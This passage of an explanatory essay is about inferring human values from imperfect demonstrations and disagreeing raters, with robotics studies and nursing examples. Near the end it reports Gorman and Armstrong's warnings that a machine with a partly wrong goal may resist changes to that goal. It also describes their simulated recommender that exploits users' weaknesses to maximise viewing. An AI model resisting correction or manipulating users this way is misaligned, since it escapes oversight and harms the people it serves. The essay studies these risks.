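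Giles and Chan then tested 25 possible reward functions on a small grid. Newcomers revealed more about the reward function than experienced demonstrators when both chose rather randomly (β = 2), but less when both chose more consistently (β = 10). A learner that made the wrong assumption about whether the demonstrator was learning gained almost nothing from 181 demonstrations. It gave the correct reward function a probability only slightly above 4%, the chance of guessing it at random.

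By contrast, a learner that correctly assumed the person was learning usually did well, even if it got some details of how the person learned wrong. When the learner treated a newcomer as experienced, the early demonstrations were the most misleading, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording them.

Hong and colleagues also tested demonstrators who hadn't finished learning and found no such failure. But each simulated demonstrator was fixed at one stage of training, so its behaviour didn't change during the recordings. Hong and colleagues also measured how far the inferred reward was from the correct one, whereas Giles and Chan measured the probability of the exact reward.

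### People who settle for good enough

People may also act imperfectly because they aren't trying to do as well as possible. According to the theory of *satisficing*, which Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, people facing a difficult decision choose an option that is good enough. A novice who lands a spacecraft without crashing may be content with a slow, jerky landing. A learner that assumes the novice was optimising might conclude that they like jerky landings.

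A 2025 method by Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoids estimating how good is good enough. (The lead author is Rushit Shah, not Rohin Shah.) It compares the imitator with each demonstration on a list of costs, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. If the imitator does at least as well on every cost, the demonstrator should find its behaviour acceptable, however much weight they give to each. Training therefore minimises the *subdominance*, which adds up over all costs

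max(0, α × (imitator's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1),

where α is a positive number that can differ between costs. The added 1 means that the imitator must beat the demonstrator by a margin of 1/α.

Suppose a driver finishes a trip in 50 minutes and brakes hard six times, and α is 0.5 for both travel time and hard braking. An imitator that takes 45 minutes and brakes hard four times has a subdominance of 0. One that takes 40 minutes but brakes hard eight times has a subdominance of 2, because the driver might care more about comfort than time.

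Once the imitator beats a poor demonstration by the margin, that demonstration no longer affects training. The method can therefore focus on the best demonstrations, or their best parts, without modeling how people err. The paper reports that its policies were guaranteed to be acceptable to demonstrators far more often than those of existing methods, and that they achieved competitive returns.

The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that engineers know which quantities matter and that people want less of each. The second assumption rules out a driver who wants to brake hard. But if Maya takes the coast road for the view and the engineers list only time and braking, the method counts a fast, smooth motorway trip as acceptable to her.

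### Noticing that no explanation fits

A robot may be able to tell that its list of possible goals is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the β of the Boltzmann formula for this. Engineers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights θ, which say how much the person cares about each feature of a movement:

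P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β × θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β × θ·Φ(x′)).

Φ(x) lists the features of the demonstrated movement x, such as its distance from a table, so θ·Φ(x) is its total cost. The sum covers the alternative movements x′. The robot starts with a probability for every combination of θ and β and updates it after each demonstration. Since only the product of β and θ affects the probabilities of the movements, the researchers fix the size of θ to make values of β comparable.

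If some θ explains the demonstrations well, the robot's belief shifts towards that θ and a high β. If none does, the best fit is a β near 0, which treats the person's choices as random. At β = 0, every θ gives the demonstrations the same probability, so the robot's belief about θ doesn't change.

In an invented example, a car considers only two possible goals for its driver, saving time and saving fuel. It scores three routes against each goal, and lower scores are better. For saving time, the motorway scores 3, the coast 4 and the centre 5. For saving fuel, the coast scores 3, the centre 4 and the motorway 5. The car starts by giving equal probability to both goals and to three values of β. One driver takes the coast route three times to save fuel. Another drives through the centre three times to pass a bakery, a goal the car doesn't consider.

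| Three trips by | Belief that β is 0 | Belief that β is 3 | Belief in fuel, β estimated | Belief in fuel, β fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 6% | 69% | 96% | 99.99% |
| Centre | 83% | 0.1% | 58% | 99.99% |

With β fixed at 3, the car is equally certain about both drivers, because saving fuel explains the trips through the centre poorly, but better than saving time does. When the car estimates β instead, it learns little from the driver who visits the bakery.

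Bobu and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot arm that moves a cup and considers three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot identified the right feature and inferred the highest β. After a real person's less precise demonstration, it still identified the right feature but inferred a lower β. When a simulated person kept the cup away from someone's body, a distance the robot didn't consider, its belief stayed spread over all the goals and it inferred the lowest β.

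The researchers also apply the idea to physical corrections, in which someone pushes the robot's arm while it moves. A robot that infers a low β can stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the push and carry on. The better choice depends on why β is low, which the robot can't tell from β alone. The person may have bumped the arm by accident, may have been demonstrating a different task, or may care about something missing from the robot's list. Ignoring the push is right in the first two cases, but in the third the robot would keep ignoring what the person wants.

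Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may also make the opposite error, explaining an unfamiliar goal fairly well with the goals on its list and mistaking the difference for the person's slight clumsiness. They expect this to happen more often as the list grows, and think that only much more human input can solve it. In the extreme case, the list would include a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person does. It would explain every demonstration perfectly, so β would always be high and the warning would never appear.

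A single β applies to everything in a person's input. Merker and colleagues instead use a separate β for each feature. Their robot asks about features that the teacher neglected. When it asks someone to concentrate on one feature, it sets β to 0 for all the others and draws no conclusions about them from the answer.

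## How far do these results carry over to learning human values?

The results carry over only in part. A consistent majority can mislead a learner about values just as it can about routes, but most of the remedies require something, such as an agreed measure of success, that nobody can supply for human values in general. In a narrow field like nursing, people can supply some of what the remedies need, but choosing the relevant records still means deciding what good care is. Researchers disagree about how much a machine must know about good care before it acts.

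### Records from understaffed wards

In an invented example, an assistant must learn to care for an elderly patient by studying recordings of 100 evening visits by nurses. Giving medicines, helping the patient wash and sitting to talk take five minutes each. Ninety visits were in understaffed wards, where nurses had ten minutes per patient and skipped the conversation. The other ten were in well-staffed wards, where nurses had fifteen minutes and did all three tasks.

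Real wards show a similar pattern. Connolly, Matthews and Kirwan (2025), in *Nurses’ and older patients’ perspectives on missed nursing care*, surveyed 145 nurses and 151 patients aged 65 or over in an Irish hospital. Both groups reported that staff often missed mouth care and helping patients to move about, and the nurses named staff shortages and urgent situations as significant reasons. Only about 16% of invited nurses took part, so those with complaints may be overrepresented, but other surveys also found that nurses often leave care undone. According to the review *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, nurses in five studies most often left out comforting and talking to patients, with figures from 46% of nurses in England to 82% in Germany. In *Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services*,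 only 6.7% of nurses in 2022 said they had completed all required care on their last shift.

An assistant that cloned the 100 visits would talk to the patient one evening in ten. A feasibility filter wouldn't help, because the assistant could give the medicines, help with washing and leave. An outlier filter would make things worse by removing the ten visits that included a conversation.

Inferring the nurses' goals works better, but only if the learner takes the time limit into account. If it assumes that nurses could have stayed as long as they liked, it infers that conversation has no value. If it accounts for the ten-minute limit, it infers only that they put medicines and washing first. The fifteen-minute visits then show that conversation has some value, much as the driver with the unreliable van revealed what the other driver's behaviour left unclear.

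That inference assumes that nurses on both kinds of ward want the same things. Connolly and colleagues describe a model of missed care in which group norms, beliefs and habits also influence what nurses leave out. After years without time to talk, some nurses may not talk even when an evening is quiet, and a learner could mistake their habit for a preference.

### Five assumptions and their counterparts

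Methods for learning from mixed data rely on some or all of the assumptions in the table. The robotics papers don't extend these assumptions to human values, so most of the counterparts for human values are arguments for the reader to judge rather than research findings.

| Assumption in the technical work | Counterpart in learning care |
|---|---|
| All demonstrators share a reward function | Nurses, patients and families want the same things from care |
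| The learner can test what is feasible | The assistant can find out what nurses would do with more time |
| Someone knows the return of each demonstration | Someone can score how good each visit was |
| The relevant data come from one well-behaved source | One group of carers shows good care, apart from chance variation |
| Someone can supply trusted examples | Someone can recognise good care, even for unusual patients |

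An assistant could plausibly test what its own body can do. If a simulator shows that the assistant is too weak to lift a patient, it shouldn't copy a nurse who does. But the missing information is about the nurses' limits. A hospital could add staff to one ward and see what changes, but nobody can rerun a society with less poverty or more free time to see what people would choose.

Each visit can be scored, but the score will be incomplete. Connolly and colleagues compared two standard questionnaires about missed care with a framework that lists the elements of good nursing. The nurses' questionnaire covered 42.1% of the elements and the patients' questionnaire covered 73.7%. An assistant that maximised a score from either one would have no reason to provide the elements it left out. The two groups also noticed different omissions, with nurses often reporting missed care conferences and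 patients often reporting that they didn't know who their nurse was. For values in general, a correct score for every action would already contain the information the learner is trying to find.

Charikar and colleagues' guarantees require a fraction α of the data to come from one well-behaved distribution, whatever the rest looks like. Human judgements may not divide this way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's answers varied within a theme, compared with random answers. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied continuously, with no gap between good and bad raters in either of two datasets. Without a gap, the value of α depends on how much inconsistency the engineers accept.

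Trusted examples from patients, who seem the natural source, may not represent everyone who needs care. The Irish survey included only patients who were alert, could consent and had been in hospital for at least three days. The researchers had good reasons for this, but an assistant trained on the answers might know little about caring for someone with dementia, just as the car learned nothing about driving at night from trusted daytime trips. People's stated preferences also often differ from those they reveal in their choices, as Kirk notes in *Putting the H Back in RLHF*.

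Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, come closest to comparing values with trusted data. They argue that a machine can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour alone, and that normative assumptions have to serve as its labelled examples. One such assumption is that someone red-faced and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad; another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They consider a complete list too complex to write by hand. The comparison is limited because engineers can check a trusted trip to the harbour by seeing where the car ends up, but no similar test shows whether a normative assumption is correct.

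### Teachers who share a reward, with individual deviations

The remaining assumption is that everyone shares a reward function. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, relax it slightly. In their model, teacher i gives the features of an outcome the weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where w* is common to everyone and ηᵢ is a random deviation, drawn independently for each teacher from the same distribution. Each teacher acts perfectly according to their own weights. The learner watches them all and tries to find a policy that is good under w*, which it never sees.

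A learner can at least match the average teacher. Rewards are weighted sums of features, so two policies with the same average features earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. For example, if the demonstrated visits average two minutes of conversation and one of walking, any policy with the same averages is equally good, however much each minute is worth. Two standard algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning already match these averages.

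The guarantee requires many teachers. With d features, a discount factor γ, a permitted error ε and a probability of failure δ, their number must be at least

72 × d × ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²).

This comes to about 133,000 teachers for five features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an error of 1 on a total reward of at most about 22. Noothigattu and colleagues expect large datasets to be available and cite an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that used data from 1.3 million people.

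The average teacher is also provably close to the best policy if the deviations are small. The gap can grow with the size of the deviations and the number of features. Adding teachers doesn't close it, because the average always includes people who act on somewhat wrong weights.

Sometimes a learner can do better than the average teacher. In an invented example, nurses can help a patient wash in three ways, and the common weights for comfort and independence are both 1. Each nurse's own weights vary around these with a standard deviation of 1.

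| Way of helping | Comfort | Independence | Reward under the common weights | Nurses who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing the patient | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Helping only where needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Leaving the patient to manage | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 39% |

Most nurses lean towards comfort or independence, so they choose the best way of helping least often. Noothigattu and colleagues tested an algorithm on problems of this form, with 500 simulated teachers. It looks for the shared weights that best explain how often teachers make each choice. Except at extreme settings, the algorithm found the best option every time, even where the most common choice was wrong. However, it covers only single decisions with Gaussian deviations.

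In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than the average teacher. With more features, two sets of common weights can have different best actions and still lead teachers to make the same choices in the same proportions. Then even unlimited data can't show which set is right.

### Is there a common moral grammar?

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that their method could one day align a machine with the values of society. They defend the idea of a common reward with an analogy that the philosopher John Rawls drew from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Chomsky argued that competent speakers know the grammar of their language but make mistakes for reasons such as distraction and limited memory. Rawls claimed that people likewise share moral rules but follow them only approximately. Noothigattu and colleagues add that work in moral psychology has supported this theory.

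Even if Rawls is right, the model also requires the deviations to be independent, and short staffing pushes every nurse in the understaffed wards in the same direction. The learner can allow for this if engineers include the time limit in its description of the ward. Otherwise, the learner may still leave after ten minutes, even if it matches the average nurse perfectly.

The paper's ethics statement warns that a machine may behave badly if its teachers' values don't centre on a reasonable moral system, and recommends choosing the teachers carefully. But engineers can only choose well if they already have a view of which moral systems are reasonable.

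### How much people disagree

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, often controversial ones, and rated up to four models' replies to their opening message.

People largely agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at only 54 on average, with a wide spread. Ratings also differed between people who asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, so differences in topic don't explain all the disagreement.

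No model satisfied a majority. In the American sample, the model people chose most often had a 45% chance of winning against three others picked at random. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. Letting 100 white participants choose appeared to serve the whole population better on average than letting a representative sample of 100 choose, but it left non-white participants worse off.

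This is evidence against a single reward for everyone, but only indirect evidence about moral values. The ratings concerned short chatbot replies and partly reflected formatting and refusals to answer, and all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested values more directly, with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to express different values, such as a traditional or a secular outlook. In every country, the overall scores had a single peak near the balanced replies. A common reward with individual deviations could produce this pattern. But a substantial share of people in each country scored far from the centre, in every combination of the two value dimensions studied. The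 data don't show whether to treat those people as mistaken or as having different values that deserve respect.

Recorded choices may also understate disagreement, because people can choose only from what is on offer. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four replies in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four replies that represent diverse values raised the share to 60%. Standard training methods struggled to learn preferences about such values from PRISM's original replies. The ten-minute visits have the same problem, since a patient who can choose only between washing now and washing later can't show that they want company.

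### Why relevance is partly a moral judgement

Suppose four of the 100 visits show patients who, for religious reasons, accept help with washing only from a nurse of the same sex. In another four, a nurse handles a patient roughly. An outlier filter may remove all eight visits because they are unusual. Most engineers would want the assistant to respect the patients' wishes and not to copy the rough handling, but they can't derive that distinction from how often each occurs. They have to make a moral judgement about which behaviour a care assistant should learn.

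Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that common filters for careless raters often remove people who simply disagree. They used two datasets in which other checks had identified the careless raters. One contained judgements of harmful language from 123 people, 15% of whom were careless, and the other contained opinions from 207 crowdworkers about their work, 19% of whom were careless.

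Removing fewer than 5% of raters worked best. When more were removed, every filter moved the average answer further from the honest raters' average. Most careless raters looked just like honest ones, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always clicks the most common answer can pass a filter based on agreement because many other people gave that answer too, while an honest person with a rare opinion looks suspicious.

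Careful raters can also disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined online posts that some raters called hateful and others called offensive. The raters had also highlighted the words that justified their label. Those who disagreed about the label highlighted similar words about as often as those who agreed. The raters who disagreed had apparently noticed the same evidence but differed on what counts as hateful. With three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, the data can't show whether culture or personal interpretation explains the difference.

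*NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Its statistical model uses raters' backgrounds to remove careless answers while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On artificial data with such disagreements, it recovered the correct answers better than traditional methods. But it can preserve a group's views only if the data identify the group's members, so engineers still have to decide which differences between people to record.

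### Does keeping every judgement avoid the problem?

Engineers could refuse to filter at all. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset built from international surveys of values, comes close to this. In its ethics statement, the researchers say that they "do not impose" their own values and that they preserve the surveys' values unchanged. They leave conflicts between those values for others to resolve.

But keeping all the data is also a value judgement. In the care example, the unfiltered records favour ten-minute visits by nine to one and include the rough handling. Counting every visit equally gives patients with long stays more influence, while counting every patient equally still gives a large understaffed hospital more influence than a small well-staffed one. An ordinary reward model also doesn't account for how much each person cares, as the example of grant information for low-income students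 showed.

Kirk and colleagues also ask whether there are limits to legitimate feedback. People may want something that harms them because they are short-sighted or poorly informed, such as a patient who asks to stay in bed all week. They may also want something that conflicts with other people's interests, such as a patient who demands a nurse's attention all evening. Kirk and colleagues don't settle where the limits lie, but they recommend being open about how individuals disagree before combining their feedback into one result.

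Asking people directly can separate their wishes from their circumstances. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study with more than 150 participants from each community, argues that researchers should ask people which values they put first instead of inferring this from ambiguous choices. Within a community, stated priorities were fairly similar across situations on the same topic, so some answers may be reusable in related cases. A patient could tell the assistant that company matters more than a thorough wash, which it could not learn from a ten-minute visit. But someone must still decide what to do when patients, families and nurses give different answers.

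### How much of human values must a machine learn?

Gorman and Armstrong argue that a machine may need to know most or all human preferences before anyone deploys it without restrictions. They expect developers to proceed by trial and error, adding normative assumptions and watching what the machine does. Until the developers finish, the machine pursues a partly wrong goal. If it becomes powerful during that time, it may try to prevent further changes to its goal.

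Rohin Shah would settle for an adequate understanding that improves with use. On this view, an assistant that never starts a conversation isn't a serious problem as long as a patient can ask for one and the assistant adapts.

The disagreement depends on whether people will notice a machine's mistakes and still be able to correct them. A patient with severe dementia may be unable to complain. If staff and families have known only understaffed wards, they may also see a ten-minute visit as normal, and then nobody corrects the assistant. On the other hand, waiting for a complete account of human values could mean never using the assistant. The two positions are easier to reconcile when the assistant is confined to one ward and supervised by nurses who can switch it off, because Gorman and Armstrong's requirement applies to unrestricted deployment.

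### The danger of learning how people err

Learning people's irrationalities could help a machine separate their values from their mistakes, but Gorman and Armstrong warn that it could also use this knowledge to exploit them. They illustrate the danger with a simulated system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to make the user watch it to the end. Five features of a video concern the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five concern irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes the video is

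exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The value of watching it, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100Δ_R². The tricks therefore make people watch without giving them anything. The table applies the formulas to two invented videos.

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance that the user finishes it | Value to the user |
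|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the user's preferences | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | 5 |
| Exploits the user's weaknesses | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A system that maximises viewing picks the second video. In the simulations, users finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a system that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses, but the average value of those videos to them was about −2.4. When a system always chose the video the user would prefer, users finished only 46%, but the average value was about 3.

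Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems that maximised viewing but started out knowing only people's preferences or only their weaknesses. The one that knew only the preferences did the least harm at first, and the one that knew only the weaknesses did the most. They conclude that it is more dangerous for a machine to know people's irrationalities than their values.

The simulation supports this for systems with the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that knowing people's weaknesses makes a system harmful when it tries to serve the user. Withholding that knowledge also doesn't offer lasting protection, because the system that started out knowing only people's preferences learned their weaknesses from what they watched and became more harmful over time.

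The same knowledge of biases made the inferred rewards more accurate in experiments by Rohin Shah and his colleagues. An assistant might learn, for example, that a patient agrees to anything when tired. It could then save important questions for the morning, or ask late at night for permission to skip the next day's walk. Gorman and Armstrong recommend learning values directly instead of learning biases and deducing the values from behaviour. The assistant would then ask patients what they want before studying how they make decisions, but it could not do this with patients who can no longer answer.
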